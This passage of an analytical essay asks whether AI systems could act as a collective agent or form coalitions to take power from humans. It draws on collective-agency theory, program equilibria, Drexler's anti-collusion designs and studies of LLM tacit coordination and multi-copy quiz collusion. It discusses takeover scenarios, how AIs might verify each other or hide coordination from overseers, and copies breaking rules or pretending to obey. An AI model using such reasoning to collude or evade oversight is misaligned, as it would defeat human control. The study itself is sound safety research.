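Separate agents can also make up a larger agent, as the employees of a company do. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the best-known theory of how this happens. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, says an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on its environment to get what it wants, based on what it believes. A company can meet these conditions through its accounts, its strategy and its staff.

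List takes such agents seriously because social scientists can't explain some groups' behaviour without them. Economists treat a firm as a single profit-maximiser, and scholars of the Cold War treat the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. If the best explanation of a group's behaviour has to treat it as an agent, List thinks there is provisional reason to believe it is one, even if its members disagree bitterly. The pedestrians on a street don't pass this test. Neither do workers on strike, because they still act as individuals, however well they cooperate. By this standard, a coalition of AI systems is not yet a collective agent.

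A collective agent's views can also differ from those of most of its members. Suppose three AI systems decide by majority vote whether to attack humans. They agree that they should attack only if human defences are weak and the victory would last.

| | Are defences weak? | Would victory last? | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System 2 | Yes | No | No |
| System 3 | No | Yes | No |
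| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each system's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for attacking and rejects the attack, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. If the systems vote on the two reasons and let the conclusion follow, they attack, although two of the three think they shouldn't; if they vote only on the conclusion, they don't attack. Predicting what the group would do therefore requires knowing the voting procedure, even for someone who knows exactly what each system believes and wants.

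If each voter is equally likely to hold any of the four consistent combinations of views on the two questions, three voters end up in the dilemma about 9 percent of the time, and a very large electorate about 25 percent of the time. List and Pettit proved more generally that, on logically connected questions, no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group views if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, gives each member equal weight, and settles each question in the same way from the members' answers to that question alone. A group that wants to act consistently has to give up at least one of these properties, for example by letting its answers to some questions dictate its answers to others.

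Other philosophers require more of the members' mental states. Michael Bratman holds that when two people paint a house together, each intends that they paint it together through plans that mesh. Their plans don't mesh if one plans to paint it all red and the other all blue, and neither will compromise. Each must also know about the other's intention, know that the other knows, and so on. Margaret Gilbert requires a joint commitment. People create one by openly showing each other that they are ready to act together, and no one can cancel it alone. So if two people are walking together and one leaves without a word, the other has a right to complain.

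Bratman's and Gilbert's conditions are stricter than List and Pettit's in one respect, since List and Pettit allow that a group can sometimes be an agent without its members sharing an intention of this kind. They are easier to meet in another, because two people on a walk can satisfy them without the accounts or strategy of a firm. AI systems at rival companies would struggle to meet either set of conditions as long as humans watched their messages. But these conditions mostly describe how agents can act together while remaining separate, and whether AI systems from different developers could merge or form alliances is a further question.

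### What would make decisions in a market?

Suppose the 60,000 copies mainly meet as buyers and sellers. Prices then partly serve as a decision procedure, without meetings or votes. When a power station fails, the price of electricity rises, other stations produce more, factories use less, and the shortage shrinks. An observer might say that the market wants to keep the lights on, and this would predict its behaviour quite well for as long as keeping them on was profitable. If a price cap made reserve stations unprofitable, their owners would close them and there would eventually be blackouts.

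Prices also settle only some questions. They help determine how much electricity to produce and who gets it, but it is hard to think of a price that would settle whether to overthrow humanity. And a group of rational traders does not necessarily behave like one rational trader. Economists proved in the 1970s that the total demand of many consistent consumers need not look like that of any single consistent consumer.

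*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a population of AI agents is a society only if it meets four criteria. Each member has its own objective, which it can pursue even when this conflicts with the system's purpose. The members live under shared rules, they make their own decisions, and enough of them interact for long enough to produce patterns that can't be explained by any one member. On this view, a planner, a coder and a reviewer that jointly write software are not a society. They have different jobs but no objectives apart from the project, so the whole system is the smallest unit that acts independently. The paper contrasts a society with this kind of "hive-mind," which is much closer to what the pessimist's reply requires.

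A population can also be neither a society nor a single agent. AI agents scattered across the internet with no common rules are just a crowd. Trading programs that rigidly execute their owners' strategies make up a society of firms, because the firms make the decisions. The same could be true of AI systems that only carried out their developers' plans, and if such systems took over, the agents to worry about would be the developers.

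A population could also acquire a decision procedure if a coordinating agent assigned tasks to the rest, or if the systems adopted a voting protocol. Arbel and colleagues propose giving AI systems one deliberately. Their "A-corp" would be a company owned by humans and run by AI systems, and it could own property, make contracts and be sued. AI managers would have reason to share control only with systems that shared their goals, since others might squander the company's money and computing power. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, and those that survived would tend to pursue coherent goals. This would make AI agents easier to count and deter, but it would also turn loosely connected copies into collective agents, which is a drawback for anyone relying on AI systems being unable to act as one.

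### Replacing many agents with one

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, give a mathematical test that ignores what the members think of one another. They begin with a detailed causal model of a group, which covers what each agent can do, what it wants and what affects what. They then look for a simpler model in which one rational agent stands in for the group. The group is a collective agent if the simpler model correctly predicts how it responds to interventions, meaning deliberate changes to its circumstances or its members' incentives. In outline, for every intervention y that the simpler model can represent,

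τ(outcome of the detailed model after y) = outcome of the simpler model after ω(y),

where ω translates interventions into the simpler model's terms and τ does the same for outcomes. Where the outcomes are uncertain, the two sides must have the same probabilities. Observation alone isn't enough, because having a goal is partly a matter of what one would have done if things had been different.

Their main example is actor-critic learning, a common way of training AI systems. One component, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's score is the critic's prediction, and the critic's score depends only on how accurate that prediction is. Neither component is trying to maximise the reward itself, yet the system as a whole seems to be.

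Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 leads there with probability 0.7; otherwise the system ends up in state 0. State 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and state 0 gives the same reward with probability 0.1. The expected reward is then 0.26 for action 0 and 0.66 for action 1. An accurate critic predicts these values, so the actor picks action 1. Swapping the two states' reward probabilities changes the expected rewards to 0.74 and 0.34, so the critic revises its predictions and the actor switches to action 0. A model with a single reward-maximising agent correctly predicts the action in both cases without including the critic.

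Other researchers had already suggested this single-agent picture, and Jørgensen and colleagues proved that it satisfies their definition. The result matters for safety because a standard method for detecting incentives finds that neither component alone has an incentive to influence the state, even though the combined system does. Pessimists can fairly point out that inspecting AI systems one at a time could miss a goal that only the group has. But the actor and critic are tightly connected, since the critic's output is the actor's score, and systems that rival companies train separately usually have no such connection.

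Jørgensen and colleagues also show that sharing a goal isn't always enough to make two agents a collective agent. In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and share a single payoff. They get 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If each agent chooses its best response to the other's choice, both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because switching alone would reduce the payoff from 1 to nothing. A single agent making both choices would pick 1 for each, so a model that treats the pair as one agent makes a wrong prediction, and the pair is not a collective agent. If each agent instead chooses as though the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1, and the pair is a collective agent.

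The copies of Alder and Birch-1, which all want theorems, could be in the same position. The example is equally a reason not to treat copies of one model as a single agent just because they want the same things, since how they reason about one another also matters.

### Goals that fit anything

Anything can count as an agent if the description is vague enough. A rock, for example, can be described as an agent with no preferences, for which every possible behaviour is equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that assigning the rock such a goal leads to no false predictions, but to no informative ones either. They call an agent non-trivial only if its policy, the rule by which it acts, changes in response to at least some change elsewhere in the model.

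This test excludes the rock, but a system whose policy changes for any reason at all could still pass with the same empty goal. It also helps to ask whether a proposed goal would rule anything out. "The AI population wants to increase its influence" is nearly empty if buying computers, selling computers and doing nothing would all count as ways to increase influence.

Proposition 16 of the paper is roughly that a group is at most a trivial agent if none of its members ever changes its policy in response to changes elsewhere. For example, if a thousand investors each buy ten shares a month no matter what, changing the tax on shares won't change their total purchases, and it isn't useful to say that the investors collectively want anything.

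The result also assumes that the simpler model is a strong abstraction, which means that every change it allows corresponds to some change in the detailed model. The translation must also preserve all the information the group's decision depends on. If the translation lumped different situations together, the group could seem to change its policy when only its situation had changed.

Proposition 16 concerns policies, and a fixed policy can produce very different actions in different situations. The weights of a deployed language model may never change, but the model can read about a new opportunity and make a new plan. Depending on how a researcher draws the causal model, that could count as following a fixed policy, so the proposition could apply to a group of such models without ruling out a dangerous plan. Jørgensen and colleagues present the proposition only as a first example of the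 results that a fuller theory would need.

### Five countries, three ways of voting

The same researchers tested their approach in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's benefit is

U = aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from person to person. The interventions lower people's taste for pollution, a, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might. The simpler model has only five agents, one for each country, with a formula of the same shape. A neural network learned from 1,000 sets of interventions how to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, and the researchers tested it on 500 new sets. For comparison, the baseline always predicts the result that would have occurred without any intervention.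 For a random dictator, where that result varies, it predicts the average.

| Voting method | How a country decides | Error of the one-agent-per-country model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | Payments make it best for citizens to report honestly, and the country maximises their total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | The country takes the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
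| Random dictator | A randomly drawn citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The errors are averages over the tests, summed across the five countries. Treating each country as an agent cuts the error by 95 percent under VCG voting and about 89 percent under median voting, but raises it by about 9 percent under a random dictator. The citizens are the same in all three cases, so the differences come from the procedure, much as they do in the discursive dilemma.

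The median result is the most informative one because nothing in the setup guaranteed that median voting would work nearly as well as VCG voting. Under VCG voting, a country maximises the sum of its citizens' benefits, which has the same form as the formula for a single agent. The model was therefore bound to fit exactly, apart from errors in the neural network's estimates.

On any one draw, a country with a dictator behaves like an agent with the dictator's preferences. Dictatorship still does worst because the next draw may produce a different dictator, so nobody can predict the country's behaviour from one stable set of preferences. A group of AI systems whose leadership changed unpredictably would have similar trouble sticking to a long plan for taking power. A model that allowed countries to have random preferences might do better, so the failure depends partly on the kind of model used.

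Agency comes in degrees here because the simpler model can be more or less accurate. Hardly any real group would count as one agent if the model had to be perfect. If some error is acceptable, whether a group counts depends on how much error is allowed and which interventions are considered. The five countries behave like agents when people's taste for pollution changes, but that doesn't show how they would respond to a threat of war. A population of AI systems could likewise act like one agent in running a supply chain but like thousands of agents in overthrowing humans. The pessimist's reply requires the population to act as one agent in cases like overthrowing humans.

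Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their framework to language models, for instance to safety schemes in which two AI systems debate in front of a judge. Such schemes would fail if the debaters worked together toward some other goal instead of opposing each other. The simulation is a proof of concept with deliberately simple citizens, so it doesn't show that the test would work on systems that know about it.

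### Does "the population wants X" predict anything?

One test of a claim that the AI population wants something is whether it predicts behavior that the members' separate goals do not. If the 60,000 copies start buying more computing power, that is weak evidence that they collectively want it, because their separate goals already predict the purchases. Alder's models need computers to prove theorems, Birch-2's copies need them to stay running, and Cedar's models could use them to plan land purchases.

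A better test uses a situation in which the two explanations predict different behavior. A researcher could offer a copy of Cedar-1 the chance to give its spare computing power to a copy of Alder-1, which would use it to acquire a lot more. Cedar-1 would get no forest out of this, now or later. The copy should make the gift if the population has a goal of its own and can act on it, but refuse if Cedar-1 acts only for the sake of forests. Another test is to switch off the copies that do some essential job and see whether others take it over even when they lose by doing so. The researcher would first have to remove any payment for the job, because an ordinary market also fills gaps when filling them is profitable.

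This standard is stricter than the one Jørgensen and colleagues use. Someone who knew the goals of the actor and the critic, and exactly how they were connected, could predict everything the pair would do without mentioning a collective agent. Treating the pair as one agent is still useful because it reveals an incentive that is easy to miss when looking at each part separately. So "separate goals" should mean each member's goal by itself, before anyone works out how the members affect one another. That fuller calculation is also worth doing when it is possible.

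The test is more convincing when the person making the claim says in advance what the population would not do if it wanted X. Using several different interventions also helps, since a single gift might be a fluke or a mistake. A positive result should count for more than a negative one, because a disloyal collective agent that recognised the test could have its members act as though they were unconnected.

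If the claim keeps failing, the systems could still form an alliance, or each could turn on humans for its own reasons. But anyone who predicts either outcome has to explain it from the separate systems' motives and expectations, rather than simply appeal to what the population wants.

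## Whether separately built systems could form a coalition

Alder's models have goals concerning theorems and Cedar's have goals concerning forest or farmland, so they are clearly separate agents. They could still agree to take power from humans and divide the land afterwards. If AI systems can form such a coalition, the pessimist's reply mostly holds, because the members would be making a joint choice that nobody had been able to test. But they would first have to find each other, agree on terms and trust each other to keep them, and humans might notice at any point.

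People who expect AI systems to form coalitions easily mostly point to abilities that humans lack, such as reading a partner's code or building a new mind together. Sceptics answer that humans decide how to build and connect the systems, and can make conspiracy difficult.

### Trade or merge

In *trade or merge?* (2008), a short message to a mailing list, the cryptographer Wei Dai compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. Companies can trade, which means haggling over terms, enforcing contracts and missing some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Or they can merge, which removes some of these costs but adds others, because managers don't always do what a company's owners want. Dai suggested that merging might suit AIs much better, because they could build a third AI to pursue a combination of their goals, and it would presumably have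 no private interests.

In the simplest version, the new AI would maximise

w × (Alder's goal) + (1 − w) × (Cedar's goal),

where the weight w depends on each side's bargaining position. Suppose that fighting would give each side an even chance of controlling everything, but would destroy a fifth of what they were fighting over. Each could then expect to end up with 40 percent. A guaranteed half is better for both, and so is any other split that leaves each with more than 40 percent. They would still have to pick one, and people often lose good deals by holding out for better ones.

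Once two AIs have merged, they are a single agent, and the pessimist's reply applies to it as to any other. The trust problem arises before they merge. Supporters of the idea picture the two AIs agreeing on a design for a new AI, building it where both can watch, and handing over their resources a little at a time, so that neither gains much by cheating at any one step. This seems workable for AIs that own their computers and can act openly. It is much harder to imagine for two models that run on their developers' machines, own nothing and would have to build the new AI in secret.

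Dai returned to the subject in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* and drew two conclusions. One was that working to preserve today's laws would probably achieve little, because AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace. Dai was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared humans in a world of far more capable robots to retirees, who have few skills to offer and so mostly want to live in a country that will respect their property. Hanson thought people could live comfortably on their savings if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people.

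Dai also concluded that a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets humans shut it down or change how it works, could hardly merge with one that isn't corrigible. Dai sees this as a competitive handicap, and so as a problem for anyone hoping that safe AI can keep up with unsafe AI. It is also a reason to doubt that a coalition could form early on. If Alder can retrain its model next month, the model's promises are only reliable until then, and a partner that knows this has little reason to rely on them.

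### A balance of power without humans

Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences able to verify each other's reasoning would form a natural coalition. There might well be a balance of power, but it would be a balance among AIs, and humans would have no part in it. He and Soares expand on this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of their book's online supplement. They suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds for honesty, redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly oversee the construction of a third AI to represent them both. Humans couldn't join such deals, because they would not be skilled enough to propose a trustworthy design or to recognise one that would cheat them. (Yudkowsky and Soares don't insist that there will be several comparable AIs in the first place; they call that a hard question.)

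The AIs might worry that a partner willing to betray humans would betray them too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from a hen. Similarly, an AI could consistently respect other AIs' property while ignoring that of humans.

That is true, but it mainly reassures equals. An AI that expects to fall behind its partners has to consider whether they will eventually treat it as another farmer or as another hen. If it can read their minds and finds a lasting commitment there, it needn't worry. Without that ability, it can take little reassurance from the farmer's good reputation with his neighbours.

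Critics of the coalition argument have pointed out that prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with any one client, yet don't band together against the public. Yudkowsky replies that lawyers couldn't wipe out everyone else even if they tried. Armies are a better comparison, since many could overthrow their governments and most don't. But soldiers usually care about some of the people they would be attacking, and the two sides disagree about whether AI systems would care in the same way.

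### Programs that read each other

Computer scientists have worked out a precise version of mutual verification using the prisoner's dilemma, the same type of game as Salib and Goldstein's. Each player either cooperates or cheats (the usual word is "defects," which has a different meaning here). In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), cheating raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

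| | Other cooperates | Other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 / 2 | 0 / 3 |
| Cheat | 3 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

Two rational players normally both cheat and end up with 1 each. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the simplest example, both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. Both get 2, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1.

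*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces this idea to the 1980s and calls the equilibrium brittle. Two programs that differ by a single blank line would cheat each other, so the equilibrium is no use to systems from different developers.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate without being identical. The best-known one, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it, and cheats if it doesn't. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why two FairBots don't get stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, and let □P mean that P has a proof.

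1. If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. So □P → P.
2. This follows from FairBot's code, so the statement □P → P itself has a proof.
3. A result in logic called Löb's theorem says that whenever □P → P has a proof, P has one too.
4. Both FairBots find the proof of P and cooperate.

FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. No sound proof could show this about a program that always cheats, so such a program gains nothing from meeting FairBot. Different proof-based programs also cooperate with each other, so two developers' AIs wouldn't have to agree on the same program in advance.

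Finding proofs about a complicated partner may be hopeless, though. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that simulates its partner instead. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates what the partner would do against it and copies that move. If ε is 5 percent, two such programs always end up cooperating, after about 19 nested simulations on average. A player who always cheats against this program gets an average payoff of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.1, much less than the 2 each player gets when both cooperate.

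This method works even if the partner's code is hard to interpret, but it works poorly for groups. With three players, each simulation may have to start two more. At ε = 5 percent, each starts 1.9 more on average, so the simulations multiply instead of dying out. A coalition of twenty would need an extra mechanism to prevent this.

### Trusting a partner made of weights

Language models are already fairly good at reading short programs of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers replaced the names in the code with random strings.

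Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language-model agents write programs to play for them, and revise these after reading an opponent's previous version. Agents told to deceive their opponents did not do much better than those opponents. The agents could rely on what they read because the experiment ran exactly the code each player submitted, but AI systems planning a rebellion would have no third party to ensure this.

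They would also have to read each other's weights, which are much harder to understand than a short program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast a model's opaque weights with code that people can inspect and test. Cedar's model would need to know that Alder's model really ran on the weights it was shown, and that Alder wouldn't change them next week. It would have to work out from those weights what Alder's model would do in a situation that had never arisen. It would also need to see that model's instructions and memory, because a model with the same weights can behave very differently when these change. Companies have strong reasons to keep all of this from their rivals.

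Instead of trying to understand Alder's model, Cedar's model might put a copy of it through a staged rebellion to see whether it kept its promises. According to pessimists, this kind of test tells humans little about AI systems. An AI that intended to discard its partners after victory would have as much reason to hide this as one that intended to turn on humans. So pessimists who distrust behavioural tests need some reason to think that AI systems could learn more from them than humans can.

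Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that superintelligent AIs might be able to verify each other because they understand minds far better than people do, or because they could rebuild themselves to be easy to check. They may be right. But alignment researchers also want, more than anything else, a method for checking what an AI will do when it could get away with cheating. The case for a coalition therefore depends on a period in which AI systems can verify each other and humans can't use the same methods on them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a period because they think humans will be unable to tell a sound method from a rigged one. If the methods appear while AI systems are only slightly better than people at this kind of work, it is less clear that there would be such a period.

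There is very little evidence on whether trained systems can reach a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) identifies only one published machine-learning study on the subject, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier experiment in which agents that could see each other's policies failed to settle on cooperation. The 2022 paper explores a less demanding idea, in which agents cooperate with partners that are similar enough to them. That would probably work better between copies or closely related models than between models from rival developers.

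### Drexler on making collusion fail

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can arrange AI systems so that colluding isn't worthwhile for them. He made this argument about question-answering systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and repeated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). Some systems would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to find fault with them. People would choose among the plans, more specialised systems would carry out the chosen ones in small steps, and others would monitor the results. Drexler also lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

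| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| It can succeed without some of them | A single holdout ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They differ, and some have the job of catching others |
| Any system can message any other | Information flows only through limited channels |
| They interact repeatedly and see what the others did | Each makes one decision and sees little of the others |
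| They all know that these conditions hold | They know little about their situation |

A single holdout can have a very large effect. In the threshold game with twenty systems, an attack could succeed without five of them, and a system was willing to join if it thought each of the others was about 77 percent likely to join. If one informer could ruin the attack, each of the others would have to be 98.5 percent reliable for the same chance of success.

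Drexler is answering the claim that superintelligent systems will inevitably collude. One arrangement in which they wouldn't collude is enough to refute that claim, even if other arrangements would fail. But this doesn't show that collusion is unlikely in the world that companies are actually building. A handful of developers run huge numbers of copies of a few models. The copies have the same history, often work on long tasks and can frequently exchange messages, which puts them closer to the left side of the table. Drexler does expect developers to have ordinary commercial reasons to move toward the right side, since competing proposals and independent critics produce better answers.

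Yudkowsky replies to Drexler that if twenty entities much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, it would be hubris to expect people to have stopped them. Each could model the others and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. He and Soares make a similar point in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* with a story about a few children who govern a city of sociopaths. The children use a great chest of treasure to pay any sociopath who informs on a plot, which works until the sociopaths can take the chest. If the children also ask for help with a ritual that will make them rulers forever, the sociopaths will search hardest for ways to collude just before it is complete. The ritual stands for creating an aligned superintelligence, after which disloyal AIs would never get another chance.

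The story gives a good reason why good behaviour over small stakes might not last, but it doesn't show how sociopaths, who have unusually good reasons to distrust each other, would overcome that distrust. Drexler wanted an explicit argument that collusion is inevitable, and thought that appealing to the systems' intelligence didn't provide one. He seems right to ask for it, at least for the systems he describes. A system that sees only the one question it answers can't use any other information, however clever it is. But the most valuable AI work, such as running a company or a research project, requires systems to know a lot about their situation and remember earlier events.

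### Could humans outbid the coalition?

Different goals don't prevent AI systems from cooperating. Suppose two AIs each want the whole world for their own purposes and value getting it at 1. If they leave humans in charge, they expect to be switched off, which they value at 0. Each would then prefer to overthrow humans and toss a coin for the world, which is worth 0.5.

Critics reply that humans can join coalitions too. Suppose that any two of three players (humans, Alder's AI and Cedar's AI) can defeat the third. If the AIs agree to split everything equally, humans can offer Cedar's AI 60 percent to change sides and keep 40 percent themselves. Alder's AI, which would then get nothing, can offer humans half. Some pair can always do better by abandoning the current deal, so no division is stable, and in this example the two AIs have no more reason to ally with each other than with humans.

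Pessimists reply that once AI systems are far stronger than people, human support will no longer be worth competing for. They add that humans may be unable to make offers an AI would believe, since an AI can't verify a government's intentions, just as a government can't verify an AI's by reading its weights. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems enforceable rights is partly an attempt to make such offers credible while humans still have something to offer.

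Because loyal AI systems would all want humans to do well, they would also have much less to bargain over than AIs that each wanted the world for something different. If AI systems learned to verify each other's goals, loyal ones could find each other more easily, but so could disloyal ones. That ability would not help humans if none of the powerful systems were loyal.

### Would humans see it coming?

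Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, accepts that AI systems will eventually be much better than people at coordinating. But he expects this ability to grow gradually and to vary between systems. If so, people should see power concentrating over time among AI systems that work well together, and they could pull back if the harm became too great. Barnett also expects people to hand over control of the world while AI systems are only modestly better at coordinating. The problem of a flawless coalition would then arise later, when humans were no longer in charge anyway. In the meantime, he thinks, agents with different values and unequal power will usually find that working within a legal system serves them better than war.

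Even if the ability to coordinate grows smoothly, its effects could be sudden. In the threshold game, a fairly small rise in what each system expected of the others was enough to trigger an attack. Observers watching only for attacks would not have noticed the rise. Barnett's argument is stronger if people measure the ability directly, for example by regularly asking AI systems to coordinate under supervision, though someone would still have to act on the warning.

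His point about law also has an unhappy precedent. The European powers of the nineteenth century had treaties and diplomatic conventions and fought each other anyway, but they still divided most of Africa among themselves. African rulers who relied on treaties with them often lost their land. The Europeans could compete fiercely with each other and still keep everyone else out of the settlement.

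### Matching without talking

Several groups have measured how well current models coordinate when they can't communicate. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question had several equally good answers. Participants either just picked one, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to choose the same answer as a partner. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

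When the models were just picking an answer, they agreed more than people did. When the aim was to match, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where people often used cultural cues that the models missed. Asking the models for the answer most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to human level or above. Longer reasoning didn't help. One model often produced elaborate arguments and then chose the first option on the list, though the order was random.

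The same researchers also tried a bargaining game in which two players divide valuable disks on a board without talking. A player gets a disk if both assign it to that player, and both incur a penalty if they disagree. The larger of two OpenAI models played much like a cooperative person. With the standard instructions, its human partners averaged 32.0 points, compared with 18.8 for the smaller model's partners. The models' own scores were almost the same. So greater size did help in this game, mostly because the larger model avoided pointless disputes.

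In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared people with copies of the same model. They asked 301 people and 16 models to name something in each of 12 categories, such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others would receive a reward for matching a partner's answer, or for giving a different one.

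| How often two players gave the same answer | No reason to match | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Much of the models' advantage comes from being alike, since copies agreed 58 percent of the time even with no reason to. But they also adjusted to the task. The models chose 1 about 6 percent of the time when picking any positive number, and 79 percent of the time when trying to match. The table probably understates this adjustment, because the researchers gave the advice to think thoroughly only when they offered a reward. With the same advice and no reward, copies agreed about 45 percent of the time, rather than 58. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised agreement by less than two percentage points.

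The 52 percent figure for different models is the relevant one for a coalition across developers. In the two-system version of Salib and Goldstein's game, each system had to be more than 60 percent sure the other would join before attacking. Copies would meet that threshold at 72 percent and different models wouldn't, although naming a city is much easier than planning an attack. A conspiracy also has to divide up its work, and models were much worse than people at making different choices when they needed to.

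### Up to 128 copies take a quiz

These games had only two players, and matching broke no rules. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger game in which cooperation was forbidden, designed partly in response to message boards that AI agents had set up earlier that year. Between 2 and 128 copies of a model took the same four-question quiz. The answers were random numbers, so no copy could know them from training, and each copy's private notes contained only two of the four. All the copies could write on a shared wiki, but they could read a page only by typing its exact title. The instructions prohibited sharing answers or using anyone else's, and did not mention that the other participants were copies.

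The researchers counted how often a copy that lacked an answer read it on another copy's page and used it. Averaged over five models, this collusion rate was 17 percent with 2 copies, 39 percent with 16 and 56 percent with 128. Copies of one model tend to think of the same page titles, so adding copies makes it more likely that one has posted the answer where another will look. With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13 percent for one of Alibaba's Qwen models to 93 percent for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Nobody gains power by passing on a quiz answer, so it isn't defection, but it is rule-breaking that takes more than one copy.

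Tan and colleagues found that more capable models did not collude more. They tested 14 models in groups of 16 copies of the same model, and ranked the models by their scores on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. Without the rule against sharing, collusion had no clear relationship to capability. With the rule, collusion fell as capability rose, but this trend depended on four Claude models that mostly obeyed the rule.

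One of the four, Claude Opus 4.6, never colluded while the rule was in place. When the researchers removed the rule, the model's copies converged on a single page title and used each other's answers in 55 percent of cases, so they had evidently been able to coordinate all along. A low collusion rate may therefore reflect obedience rather than inability, and obedience is no protection against a system that is only pretending to obey. Two other Claude models, however, hardly used the wiki even without the rule.

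The most relevant groups for separately built systems mixed Gemma with Qwen3-8B. All 11 mixtures colluded less than the weighted average of the two single-model groups. In groups of 4, 8 and 16 copies split evenly between the two models, the shortfall was 15, 11 and 6 percentage points, respectively. The pattern held when a smaller Qwen was added as a third model. In groups of 16, mixtures of two models fell short by 2 to 8 points and mixtures of all three by 9 to 16.

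The researchers explain this by how often copies choose the same title. Two Qwen copies did so with probability 0.30, two Gemma copies with probability 0.64, and one of each with probability only 0.054. Two copies drawn at random from an even mixture therefore match with probability

¼ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.054 + ¼ × 0.64 ≈ 0.26,

whereas the average for the two models alone is 0.47. The copies of each model formed a community of their own, and mostly found answers that their own kind had posted. In a group with four copies of each, Qwen colluded at a rate of 40 percent and Gemma at 50 percent, close to the 37 and 52 percent they reached in groups of four by themselves.

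This partly supports Drexler's view that diversity makes collusion harder. Mixing the models made each one's group smaller but did not stop collusion within it. The shortfall also shrank as the groups grew, presumably because each model then had enough copies to supply its own answers. With thousands of copies, mixing two models might make very little difference to this kind of rule-breaking. It would still keep the two communities largely apart, so an attack that needed both would have to connect them.

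Tan and colleagues also tried to predict the behaviour of large groups from that of small ones, which bears on Barnett's hope of early warning. The behaviour of pairs predicted the collusion rate in groups of 4 to 16 copies to within about 2 percentage points. With 64 or 128 copies the typical error was 7 points, and most models colluded more than predicted, partly because copies responded to what many others had already done. For example, Gemma copies in pairs posted their answers 20 percent of the time, but 63 percent of the time when the researchers showed them a page from a game with 64 copies. Small tests would have given a useful warning here but understated how much large groups collude.

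### When failure is expensive

In most of these experiments, a failed attempt carries no penalty. A copy that looks on the wrong page can still guess, and a model that names the wrong city gets no reward, so any chance of success makes it worth trying. The bargaining game did penalise disagreement, but only by a fifth of the disputed disk's value. AI systems considering a rebellion would risk retraining or shutdown, which is why the threshold game required them to be 75 percent confident. Nobody knows whether models that coordinate freely over quiz answers would still do so if one mistake could lose them everything they wanted.

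The players in the quiz also had no reason to fear each other, because a copy that posts an answer loses nothing when another copy uses it. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) looks at two games in which interests partly conflict. In one, competing firms decide how much to produce, and they cooperate by producing less to keep prices high. The agents tended to cooperate in both games when they had the opportunity, though the results depended on the models and their instructions. This is some evidence that language models will work together at the expense of outsiders, here the customers. But no firm in the game can seize its partner's profits afterwards, whereas an AI system in a victorious coalition might be able to seize everything from its partners.

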